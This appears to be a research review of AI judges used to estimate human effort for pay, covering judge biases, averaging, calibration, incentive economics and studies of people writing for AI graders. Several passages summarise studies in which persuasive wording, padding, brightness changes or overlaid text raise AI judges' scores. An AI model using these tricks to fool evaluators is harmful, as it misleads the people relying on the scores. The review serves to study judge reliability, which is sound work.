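Epoch AI's three models disagree over hours mostly because their values of *a* differ. This term can also change for a single judge when the prompt changes. *Context Over Content* (2026) kept 1,520 responses identical and varied one sentence about the consequences of the verdict. The judges became more lenient, even when the sentence described a reward, and their written reasoning didn't mention the sentence. An honest prompt for a payment scheme might well contain such a sentence, because the score decides someone's pay.

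Scores also depend on how the scoring guide and prompt are written. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift with the order of the grades in the scoring guide, the labels for those grades, and the reference answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of AI-written answers in seven languages, using three wordings of the prompt. The same judge came first under all three wordings in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion, so a payer who picks a judge using one prompt might have picked another with a different prompt.

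Telling an AI judge what the scores mean doesn't seem to make it much more reliable. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 multimodal models that scored answers about images from 1 to 10. Adding a description of the scores for three of them changed overall reliability by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Claude's estimates for software tickets were compressed, but no comparable measurement seems to exist for pictures. Multimodal judges clearly use their scales differently. On the same material, Gemini 3 Pro's scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's had one of about 1.5. Qwen may be compressing the differences or Gemini may be exaggerating them, and the spread alone isn't enough to tell which.

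### Length and ornament

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether AI models write better when promised outcomes they say they prefer, and found that they don't. In the same experiment, panels of three AI judges favoured longer texts (an association of 0.20 to 0.26) and texts with rarer words (0.10 to 0.15) across essays, grant abstracts and incident reports.

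The panels were choosing the better text, not guessing effort, and the longer texts may have been better. But for judging effort, the source of the extra length matters. The researchers had added an exhortation to the writing model's prompt, stressing the importance of doing well, and the panels preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time. A human user would have needed to paste in only a sentence or two to get that improvement.

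People also like longer answers, so a fair test compares AI judges with people on the same pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, there was practically no gap between judges and people when the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other, but the gap reached 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. The gap was largest when the question was which answer was more natural and smallest when it was which was more relevant, so a question about hours could produce a larger or smaller gap than either.

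Longer answers usually contain more content, so these figures may not reflect a preference for length alone. Lee and colleagues controlled for this by pairing each answer with a wordier version that meant the same thing. Some of the five multimodal judges they tested strongly favoured the wordier version. In pictures, the equivalent of padding is a change to surface appearance. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* that changes such as extra brightness or overlaid text can raise a multimodal judge's score for how well an image matches its instructions.

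Asking explicitly for an effort rating doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o rate AI-written answers to 1,305 tasks on seven criteria, one of which was effort and engagement. The effort ratings correlated at 0.81 with the ratings for quality, 0.83 with those for completion and for attention to detail, and 0.70 with those for creativity. No person had worked on any of the answers, so GPT-4o was rating how much effort they appeared to show, and its ratings mostly reflected how good and complete the answers were.

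A multimodal judge may also base its score on the wrong part of a submission. Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a black rectangle and left the question and answer in place. The judge should give a very low score in this case, because it can't check the answer without the image. On average, scores fell only 29% of the way to the minimum, with a drop of 91% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5% for GPT-4.1 mini. If a platform shows its judge a picture along with the maker's description, some models may mostly score the description.

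A description saying that a picture took forty hours might affect an AI judge's effort score, but no published study seems to have tested this. In the closest evidence, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording raised the scores all 14 AI judges gave to incorrect maths solutions. The increase was up to 4.2% for GPT-4o, the most resistant judge.

### A taste for AI-written text

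A model might also favour its own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 images and then score their own and one another's captions. With adjustments for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all 12 models rated their own captions higher than the other judges did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave full marks to one of its own captions that mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture.

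The method expresses the preference in standard deviations across judges, which makes models comparable but obscures how many points the preference adds to a score. The results concern only captions, so they don't show whether a model favours pictures from its own company's image generator.

In text, Mikhailov and colleagues found that AI judges favoured answers by related models in 9 of 12 cases, by 5 to 11 percentage points. The largest preference was GPT-5's for answers by GPT-4. Wen and colleagues' *LMM-Incentive* uses GPT-5 as its judge, so people who write with OpenAI's models might have an advantage. But the pattern is inconsistent. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers and marked down GPT-4's, while Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

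Other work disputes that models specifically prefer their own output. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for AI-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down, and another in which judges gave higher scores to text they found predictable, whoever wrote it.

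A bias shared by all models is worse for an effort score than one model's bias towards its own prose. If only GPT-5 favours GPT-5's prose, a platform can add judges from other companies, but this won't help if every model favours AI-written prose, because each will tend to score a person who generated the text with AI above a person who wrote it themselves.

### What averaging removes

Averaging reduces an error only if the error varies between the things averaged. Position bias does vary, because swapping the order of two answers changes which one it favors. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, judges comparing two answers picked whichever came first in both orders 15.0% of the time. Judging both orders cancels this bias, but leaves such pairs tied.

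Noise between runs also averages out easily. In Lee and colleagues' test, the variance between repeated runs was 0.8, compared with 6.1 between different samples. Scores for the same sample therefore typically varied by about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, and averaging four runs would halve that variation. More reasoning reduces the noise too. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), one judge's scores for the same answer varied by 8% of full marks at low reasoning effort and by 4% at high.

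Averaging repeated runs of the same judge doesn't reduce errors from its scale, compression or preferences, because every run shares them. Tiwari's small model had almost no noise and was still wrong. Averaging can reduce these errors only if a platform uses judges that make different mistakes.

Suppose each judge's error in log hours has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The mean of n judges then has error variance

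σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second part shrinks as the platform adds judges. The table shows this for a typical error of a factor of 2 (σ = 0.3).

| Correlation between judges' errors | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| 0.56 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.87 | 1.85 |

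If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the scores of three judges reduces the typical error only from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.9, and it costs three times as much as using one judge.

The middle rows are close to values measured for right-or-wrong verdicts, not for hours. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. These were the most accurate judges in the test, but they shared more of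 their remaining mistakes than weaker models did.

For estimates of working time, the correlation could be higher still. The close agreement between Epoch AI's models doesn't measure it directly, since good judges would also agree because they were right. But if two judges' log estimates correlate at 0.96, as those models' roughly did, and each correlates with the true hours at r, the parts that the true hours don't explain correlate at

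(0.96 − r²)/(1 − r²)

The correlation between the models' errors would be as low as 0.8 only if each model's scores correlated with actual effort at about r = 0.9. At r = 0.46, which Claude achieved on software tickets with much less information, the errors would correlate at 0.95, and a second and third model would add almost nothing.

Mixing strong and weak models makes the errors more varied, but the weak models also make more of them. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, which raised the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. More complex ways of combining votes also help little. The established methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

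Self-preference is an exception, because each model favours its own output. If one judge in three doubles the hours for its own output, the geometric mean of the three estimates rises by only 26%. Koyama and colleagues combined five models, with weights fitted to human ratings, and the preference for any one model's captions fell sharply. But agreement with people hardly changed on one test set and fell slightly on another, so most of the error must have come from something other than self-preference.

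A detailed scoring guide can make the choice of judge almost irrelevant. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, the judges used a guide that listed what a good answer contained, and replacing the two most expensive judges with the two cheapest changed the average answer's score by 2% of full marks. Nobody can yet write such a guide for estimating hours of work, because nobody knows which features of a finished picture reliably indicate how long it took. Judges could be made to agree by having them all count details, but this would increase the error they share.

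### What calibration can repair

Calibration means comparing the judge's scores for a set of works with the recorded hours, then correcting later scores to match. It can remove errors that all judges share, which averaging can't. For the judge that gave 2, 4 and 8 hours, the payer would halve each score and then square it, which gives back 1, 4 and 16.

But squaring also doubles every error in log hours, so an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 2 becomes wrong by a factor of 4. The payer can instead use the average recorded hours of works with similar scores. This keeps the typical error as small as possible, but because the judge is noisy, the longest jobs still get too few hours and the shortest too many.

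Calibrating for length is harder. If the long texts in the sample also took longer to write, the payer can't tell from the data whether the judge responded to the hours or the length. But the payer can measure the judge's bias toward length without knowing any hours, by padding a text without changing its meaning, as Lee and colleagues did, and seeing how much the score rises. The same method works for brightness in a picture or formality in an essay.

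If the AI's estimates are typically off by a factor of 2, only about 50 works with recorded hours are needed to set the overall scale to within roughly 10% (one standard error). This makes the estimated total hours about right but doesn't reduce the errors on individual works.

The correction also holds only for the people and tools in the sample. Suppose a platform calibrates its judge on illustrators who need six hours for a certain kind of picture, and a new tool then cuts this to two. The pictures look the same and get the same scores, so the platform pays for three times the hours worked. Running the judge again or adding more judges wouldn't reveal the problem. Only new recordings would, and the platform would need them whenever a popular tool changed or the model's developer updated the judge.

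A different mix of authors has the same effect, because people differ widely in how much time AI saves them, as METR's staff seemed to. Even a correction for length may not transfer between languages. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, judges favoured longer answers more than people did in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, by 7.5 to 8.9 points. In Hindi, judges favoured them 2.8 points less than people did, and this gap was close to zero without the three weakest judges. A platform that deducted hours for length based on English texts would underpay people for long Hindi texts, which needed little or no correction.

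### Who loses

Random errors largely cancel over a creator's career. If a typical error of a factor of 2 were purely random, a writer's average score over 50 texts would be off by only about 10%. A penalty for the writer's style would lower all 50 scores, so averaging would not remove it.

Concise writers are the most clearly disadvantaged. With c at 0.3, as in the first table, a text half as long gets 19% fewer hours. Its author may have spent more time than the longer text's author, because cutting a draft takes work that doesn't show in the finished text.

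An AI's score could overstate or understate a fast expert's effort. An illustrator who fills a page with detail in two hours, where most people need six, will probably get credit for six. An illustrator skilled enough to capture a likeness in a dozen lines may get credit for ten minutes, even if it took an afternoon of discarded attempts. The score understates slow beginners' effort more predictably, because their extra hours don't show in the result. Compression also lowers the score of anyone who spends a very long time on a single piece.

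An AI judge may score work in an unfamiliar style wrongly because it reacts to the style itself. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models graded answers whose content stayed the same while the writing style changed. Maths scores stayed near full marks whether a student wrote "subtract 5 from both sides" or "u gotta take away 5", but essay grades shifted strongly. Effort scores are presumably closer to essay grades, since there is no correct answer to check them against. The error can also favour the outsider, as when the multimodal models in Ochieng and colleagues' study scored the Xichangana stories far too high. If scores determine pay, even an error in this direction creates a pay gap between communities that has nothing to do with their work.

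If a creator disputes a score, checking it with a second AI model won't help much. When one of the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' test disagreed with people about a comparison, another of the five also disagreed with them 69% of the time, compared with 38% over all comparisons.

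## Why does paying for an effort score draw effort away from the work?

If a judge credits a text with 23% more hours just for being twice as long, the only harm is an inaccurate estimate, unless someone's pay depends on it. When pay does depend on it, writers have a reason to pad their texts, and padding takes time away from work that readers want. Economists studied this problem long before AI judges existed. They found that almost any information about hidden effort is worth using in a contract, but that a bonus for the wrong thing can be worse than no bonus.

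### When a noisy signal is worth using

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers a payer who sees a result, such as sales revenue, but not the effort behind it. The result also depends on luck. If the worker dislikes risk, the best contract is a compromise between encouraging effort and protecting the worker from bad luck. In one example, a maintenance worker looks after a machine, and the owner sees only how long it runs before it breaks down. With the paper's numbers, the worker puts in half as much effort as under the contract the owner would choose if effort were visible.

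A second signal, such as a supervisor's impression or an AI judge's score, can improve the contract if it is informative, meaning that it reveals something about effort that the result doesn't. In symbols, a signal y is uninformative if the probability of seeing result x and signal y, given effort a, splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort appears only in h, which doesn't contain y, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. In every other case, the payer and the worker can both gain from a contract that uses y, however noisy y is, provided y costs nothing to collect and use. A very small bonus tied to y adds almost no risk but still gives the worker some extra reason to make an effort. For example, if the machine's owner can find out which part failed, they can pay the repairer more when the repairer had no control over that part.

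*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists regard the principle as the most robust result about moral hazard. It seems to justify paying for even a poor AI effort score, but the score has to add something to what the payer already knows. GPT-4o's effort ratings mostly tracked quality, so they would add little for a payer who already measures quality. Holmstrom also gives no figure for how much a signal is worth, and points out that an informative signal may not help if the payer is limited to simple contracts, such as a fixed rate per point.

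The main limitation of Holmstrom's model is that its worker chooses only how hard to work, while real creators also choose what to work on. The model behind *LMM-Incentive* has the same limitation, since its users produce a single output called quality.

### Several tasks and one score

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as encouraging curiosity and teaching good writing. Both could be right, because when a job has several parts, a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

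One of their results concerns a building contractor. The client can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how much care the contractor takes. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and cares only about the total, not how the hours are divided. A job done without any care is worth nothing. Under these assumptions, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. With a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one task over the other and is willing to divide the hours as the client wants. With any bonus for punctuality, each hour spent on care reduces the bonus, so the contractor spends all the hours on finishing on time.

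An illustrator paid for a judge's score might likewise put effort into visible detail and neglect composition. The assumptions are strong, though. Someone who takes pride in composition won't neglect it for a few cents. The conclusion also changes if time spent on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, in which case Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus is larger.

Their theory may also explain why a newspaper pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Freelancers presumably depend on their reputation for the next commission, so they have a reason to care about quality, which a word count doesn't measure. Someone posting anonymously on a content platform has much less reason to care. A payer can also encourage an unmeasured activity by making competing activities less rewarding. A word limit, for instance, removes most of the gain from padding.

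### A model of substance and show

In 1992, the economist George Baker studied measures that respond to effort in the wrong circumstances. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, people then put their effort where the measure responds rather than where it is most useful, so the employer should offer weaker incentives. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) sets out a simple two-activity model of this kind that is easy to apply to an effort score.

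A creator chooses an amount of substance, e₁, which the payer values, and an amount of show, e₂, which only impresses the judge. Padding a text or covering a picture in fine texture would count as show. Both activities get more tiring the more of them the creator does, at a total cost of

(e₁² + e₂²)/2

The judge's score is αe₁ + βe₂, and the creator receives a fixed fee plus a bonus of b per point. A little more substance earns the creator bα per unit and costs them e₁ per unit, so they add substance until the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to show, which gives

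e₁ = bα and e₂ = bβ

The fee and the bonus only move money from the payer to the creator. Their combined surplus is therefore the value of the substance minus the cost of all the effort:

bα − b²(α² + β²)/2

This is largest when b = α/(α² + β²). The table compares two judges. Both give one point per unit of substance, but only the second gives points for show, at two per unit.

| Judge | Bonus per point | Substance | Show | Score | Surplus |
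|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores show (α = 1, β = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rewards show (α = 1, β = 2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rewards show (α = 1, β = 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Rewards show (α = 1, β = 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 |

When the judge rewards show, the best bonus is 0.2, which produces a fifth of the surplus that an undistorted score would produce with its best bonus of 1. Offering a bonus of 1 with this judge does serious harm. If there is no fixed fee, the payer spends 5 on something worth 1, and the creator puts in 2.5 worth of effort to earn it.

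A platform that watched only the scores would be misled. The score is 1 in both top rows, although the creator supplies five times as much substance in one as in the other. Raising the bonus from 0.2 to 1 makes scores five times higher but turns the surplus into a large loss.

Substance also rises fivefold because the model doesn't make the two activities compete for time. Gibbons mentions this as a limitation. For a creator with a fixed number of hours, more show would mean less substance, as it does for the contractor.

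The best bonus also depends on whether the platform can recover money through the fixed fee. If the platform can't charge people for submitting work, the fee can't go below zero. The best bonus is then 0.1, which leaves the platform with 0.05.

Gibbons distinguishes between a measure's scale and its alignment with what the payer wants. Scale doesn't matter, because if the judge doubles every score, the payer can halve the bonus and nothing else changes. Alignment depends on the ratio of β to α, and the payer can't fix it by adjusting the bonus. A ratio of one half leaves 80% of the undistorted surplus, a ratio of 2 leaves 20%, and a ratio of 10 leaves about 1%. Alignment also varies across real jobs. Gibbons describes a windscreen-fitting company where pay per installation raised output, and the retailer Sears, which dropped its mechanics' commission in 1992 after they had misled customers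 into paying for unnecessary repairs.

Generative AI can greatly reduce a score's alignment even if the judge stays the same. If a new tool cuts the effort needed to produce show by 90%, creators respond to the same bonus with ten times as much show. With α at 1 and β at 2, the best bonus drops from 0.2 to about 0.02, and the surplus falls from 0.1 to about 0.01.

### Goodhart's law

Before launching a scheme like this, a platform would probably test the judge on work that people had made without a bonus. Suppose three writers put 1, 2 and 3 units of effort into substance and the same amounts into show. The judge that rewards show gives them 3, 6 and 9 points, so its scores predict substance perfectly, at three points per unit.

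The platform starts paying for points, and writers respond by producing twice as much show as substance. Each unit of substance now comes with five points. A platform that still divides the score by three to estimate substance will overestimate it by two thirds. If the writers differ only in how tiring they find the work, the correlation between score and substance is still perfect, so checking it again wouldn't reveal the problem.

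This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The two-activity model shows exactly how people respond to the pressure and how much harm this does. The pattern that collapses is the score's rise of three points per unit of substance. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, is a little too strong here, since paying a small bonus for even the distorted score is worthwhile. The model doesn't cover failures that happen without anyone changing their behavior. For example, if a platform gives a prize to the highest of 1,000 noisy scores, a lucky error will probably account for a good deal of the winner's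 lead, even if everyone was honest.

Goodhart himself later helped to formalise the law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which analyses a prediction formula fitted to unmanipulated data and then used on people who can manipulate what it measures. People manipulate a feature more when the formula gives it more weight. If show has a weight of 2 and costs the same as in the table, each person adds 2 units of show at a cost of 2 and gains 4 points.

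A statistician who expects this can subtract 4 points from everyone's score, which makes the predictions accurate again. But people still add show, because anyone who stopped would save 2 and lose 4. The waste continues even though it no longer fools anybody, so an accurate score doesn't prove that a scheme works well.

The correction also depends on knowing how hard it is for people to manipulate the score. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between people make it impossible to remove the bias completely. On a content platform, a deduction for padding would also lower honest writers' scores.

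Hennessy and Goodhart give a reason to use several judges that is unrelated to random error: averaging different models reduces the effort wasted on show, especially when the models differ a lot. If one judge gives show a weight of 2 and another gives it none, their average has a weight of 1. People then spend 0.5 on show, compared with 2 if they faced only the judge that rewards it. The benefit would be smaller for AI judges that reward the same surface features.

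### Why noise also calls for a smaller bonus

The score in the table had no random error. Adding some doesn't change the best bonus if the creator cares only about average pay. Most people would rather not have their rent depend on a noisy score, however, so the payer has to offer them a higher fixed fee to accept the risk. In the classic model that Gibbons summarises, this risk costs

rb²σ²/2

where r measures how much the creator dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. Subtracting this from the surplus changes the best bonus to

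b = α/(α² + β² + rσ²)

With α at 1, β at 2 and rσ² at 5, the risk from a bonus of 0.2 reduces the surplus by 0.1, to zero. The best bonus is now 0.1, which gives a surplus of 0.05.

Show and noise lower the bonus in the same way, since β² and rσ² appear side by side in the formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manipulation can reduce the best incentives by exactly as much as random error does. But running the judge several times, or paying on a year's total instead of a single picture, reduces only the noise. The payer can then raise the bonus back towards 0.2, but not above it, because β is unchanged.

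Researchers usually test the effect of noise by checking whether workers in more uncertain environments get less of their pay through incentives. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports weak empirical support for this prediction.

How the bonus is calculated also matters. Many platforms would find it simpler to pay a lump sum to everyone who reaches a certain score. Gibbons warns that under such a rule, people stop trying once they pass the threshold. If someone has earned this month's bonus by the 20th, the bonus gives them no reason to work carefully for the rest of the month.

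### Scoring rules that reward real work

Computer scientists study similar problems in strategic classification, where people change their behaviour or data because an algorithm will judge them. Much of this research treats every such change as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, argue that some of it is real improvement, and ask when a scoring rule can encourage it.

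In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 to a student's performance on each. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 on the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 on the homework only. If only the test counts, the student will cheat. The teacher can get the student to study by counting both. If each is worth half the grade and marks rise in proportion to performance, an hour of studying adds 2 marks and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. The student will also study if the test has any other weight between one third and two thirds, with the rest on homework.

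This is possible because achieving both results takes longer by dishonest work than by studying. To match an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough, or 48 minutes in total, and no choice of weights would make studying the better option.

A payer can get people to do the real work if they can't produce equally good evidence with less effort in some other way. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when this condition holds, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough. When it fails, no formula in which better features never lower the score will work, however complicated, so the payer has to measure something else.

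An AI judge should therefore look for several features that real work improves together but that a cheat would have to fake separately. A finished picture is poor evidence of effort if half an hour with an image generator can match 5 hours of painting. Asking for sketches as well would help only if generating the picture and faking the sketches took at least 5 hours in total.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition is strict partly because they assume every hour of effort is equally burdensome to the student, who therefore puts all their time into whatever is rewarded most. Under that assumption, the creator in the table would produce only show. In Gibbons's model, the first few minutes of any activity are almost no burden, so the creator always produces some substance as long as the score rewards it.

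Their teacher also knows how much each activity adds to each mark. No platform has comparable figures for a multimodal judge, although padding tests would give a rough estimate of β. Keeping the scoring rule secret isn't a reliable alternative, because people can learn about it from its decisions, and those with inside knowledge get an unfair advantage. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule, which is probably closer to how creators would experience an AI judge.

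### Paying for effort or for results

In the two-activity model, effort is purely a burden. The payer wants substance and would be better off getting it without anyone having to work. A payer who can measure substance directly, and whose creators can tolerate some risk, therefore has little reason to ask how hard anyone worked.

Effort becomes worth paying for when results depend heavily on things the worker can't control. Holmstrom gives the example of farm workers, who shouldn't be held responsible for a harvest lost to a natural disaster. An illustrator whose client cancels the book is in a similar position. Some people also want the effort itself, like a teacher who assigns an essay because writing it teaches the student something.

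Even then, paying for hours can reward slowness. At $20 an hour, an illustrator who finishes a picture in two hours earns $40, while one who needs ten hours for an equally good picture earns $200. If the fast illustrator learns to do it in one hour, their pay drops to $20. Employers who pay by the hour limit this problem by choosing whom to hire and checking their progress, but a platform that pays anyone who uploads a file can do neither.

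Paying for unaided hours would give both illustrators the same amount, but someone who generated the picture in a minute would get it too.

A payer who just wants good pictures should pay for another hour only if the improvement is worth more than the hour costs. Among the Hong Kong illustrators who worked without AI, time and quality were weakly linked. At $20 an hour, that link implies a cost of roughly $11 per point of quality. Those artists chose when to stop, so the figure might be higher or lower for people who kept working because of a bonus.

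## How do people respond when an AI's score decides their reward?

The two-activity model predicts that people paid by a score will produce more of whatever raises it, but in practice they first have to guess what that is. Almog and colleagues studied those guesses in November 2024 by paying 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other.

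Each caption had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and everyone had the same three criteria: interesting, effortful and accurate. Participants got $8 for taking part and $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. Captions were ranked only against others with the same kind of grader. Someone who expected ChatGPT to grade leniently therefore had no reason to try less hard, since lenient grading would help all their competitors too.

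### Longer captions in less time

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three graduate students graded every caption from both groups.

| | Expected a graduate student | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o's grade (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' grade (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

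People who expected ChatGPT to score their captions wrote about 10% more in about 10% less time. Pasting explains the time they saved. Captions with pasted text took a little over a third as long as the others, and once Almog and colleagues accounted for pasting, the groups still differed in length but no longer in time.

The researchers used pasting as their main sign that a participant had used an outside tool, possibly an AI model. They also asked participants, and 13 admitted using something like ChatGPT. When the researchers offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 predicted that it would.

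The 9.7 percentage point increase in pasting is less certain than its reported p-value of below 0.0001 suggests. The calculation appears to treat every caption as a separate observation, but 26 people who pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds produced roughly three quarters of the pasted captions. If everyone had either always or never pasted, the gap between the groups would be only about two standard errors. A good part of the increase could be explained if a few more habitual pasters were assigned to the ChatGPT group by chance.

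At equal length, captions written for ChatGPT were graded lower in quality than captions written for a person, by 12.1 to 20.5% of a standard deviation, whether the students or GPT-4o did the grading. Without the adjustment for length, GPT-4o still preferred the captions written for a person, but the students slightly preferred the ones written for ChatGPT.

The adjustment is debatable, because the extra length was an effect of expecting ChatGPT to do the scoring. Someone paying for captions would receive the longer ones, which the students graded marginally higher. The adjustment does show that the extra words raised grades less than extra words usually did. The students gave about one more point per 100 characters, so 22 extra characters should have added about 0.22 points, but the ChatGPT group gained only 0.10.

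Participants seem to have guessed wrong about how captions would be judged. Almog and colleagues suggest that people kept captions short for human graders because they expected them to prefer concise, polished writing, but length raised the student graders' scores about twice as much as GPT-4o's. Participants had little chance to find this out, since a bonus depended on how a caption ranked against everyone else's. On a platform that shows people their scores, they could learn what raises them, and the effects could be considerably larger.

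Pride in the work may also play a part. Participants rated how happy a high score from their grader made them, apart from the money. Those with a human grader averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09.

Even so, many payers would probably accept a quality loss of this size to save on grading. Grading with GPT-4o took a day to script and run and otherwise cost almost nothing, while the three students spent an average of 54 hours each. Paying even one student would have cost $2,160, about three quarters of what all the participants together earned for writing the captions.

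### The effort grade and the seconds spent

Almog and colleagues recorded how long people spent on each of about 4,160 captions and had GPT-4o grade each caption for effort. Their data could show whether an AI's effort grade tracks the time a person spent, but the paper reports only the total score across the three grading criteria and doesn't compare the effort grades with the times.

The prompt makes a close match unlikely because it is about perceived effort and doesn't include time. GPT-4o has to rate how thoughtful the description "feels", from 0 (little or no effort) to 3 (high effort). Separate prompts for each criterion were meant to keep GPT-4o from repeating one grade, but they don't guarantee that the effort grade measures something different from the other two.

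The pasted captions took far less time than the typed ones, about a minute less each, but the students gave them higher total grades. If the effort grades followed the totals, people who pasted would have got more credit for effort despite spending less time.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and no replication with a newer one seems to exist. A better judge might not change people's behaviour much, because participants were responding to what they believed about ChatGPT. But those beliefs, and how readily people use AI for a task like this, have probably changed since 2024. Other research suggests the response isn't limited to captions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a paper on GitHub's AI code reviewer, cites experimental evidence that even positive feedback from an AI can reduce people's effort and make them rely on AI more.

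### Changing what the reward is for

Whereas Almog and colleagues changed the judge and kept the criteria the same, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) changed the criteria. In the first study, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of the participants wrote alone, and the other half had to consult a chat assistant, GPT-5 mini, at least once.

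Within each half, the instructions promised some people a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality, which for the stories meant clear organisation and correct grammar. The researchers paid everyone in a study the same bonus, but participants didn't know this while writing. No AI judge decided anyone's pay, so the studies show how people respond to a reward rule, not to an AI judge.

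People with the assistant used less of its text when the bonus was for originality. In the median pitch, 67% of the wording came from the assistant, compared with 87% when the bonus was for technical quality. The pitches written for originality also differed more from each other on six of seven measures of similarity in meaning or style. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

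The two bonuses differed in competition as well as criteria. Participants aiming for originality believed they were competing against thousands of entries for a few prizes, while anyone who met the standard could earn the bonus for technical quality. Competition alone may have led the originality group to rewrite more of the assistant's text, which makes it harder to tell whether the criteria caused the difference.

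The results on technical quality are more troubling for a platform that wants to pay for effort. Jo and Raghavan had a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, grade the finished texts on the technical criteria. People with the assistant got higher grades under both bonus rules, although they spent slightly less time writing (18.6 minutes on a story, compared with 20.6 for people who wrote alone). A platform that treated technical quality as a sign of effort would have paid more for less time. The gap in time might have been much wider without the study's rules, which set a minimum writing time and ended the session of anyone who was inactive for too long.

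Some of the effort also had little visible effect on the text. Story writers aiming for originality spent up to 50% longer writing prompts than those aiming for technical quality, without a matching gain in diversity. Pitch writers aiming for originality spent hardly any extra time on prompts, yet their pitches became clearly more diverse, probably because of their own editing.

Jo and Raghavan have published snapshots of each text taken every five seconds, along with the conversations with the assistant. Researchers could use these to test whether an AI judge can tell from a finished story how long its author worked, though only for sessions of roughly 5 to 25 minutes.

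### Cover letters after the writing tool

On Freelancer.com, an AI's score for effort-related qualities more than doubled, although nobody was trying to raise it. Applicants were writing for employers, and Galdin and Silbert calculated this tailoring score, which runs from 0 to 18, only afterward. On a small sample, the AI's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

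The table shows how the score changed when applicants spent twice as long on a proposal, based on Galdin and Silbert's regressions. The last column compares proposals by the same person.

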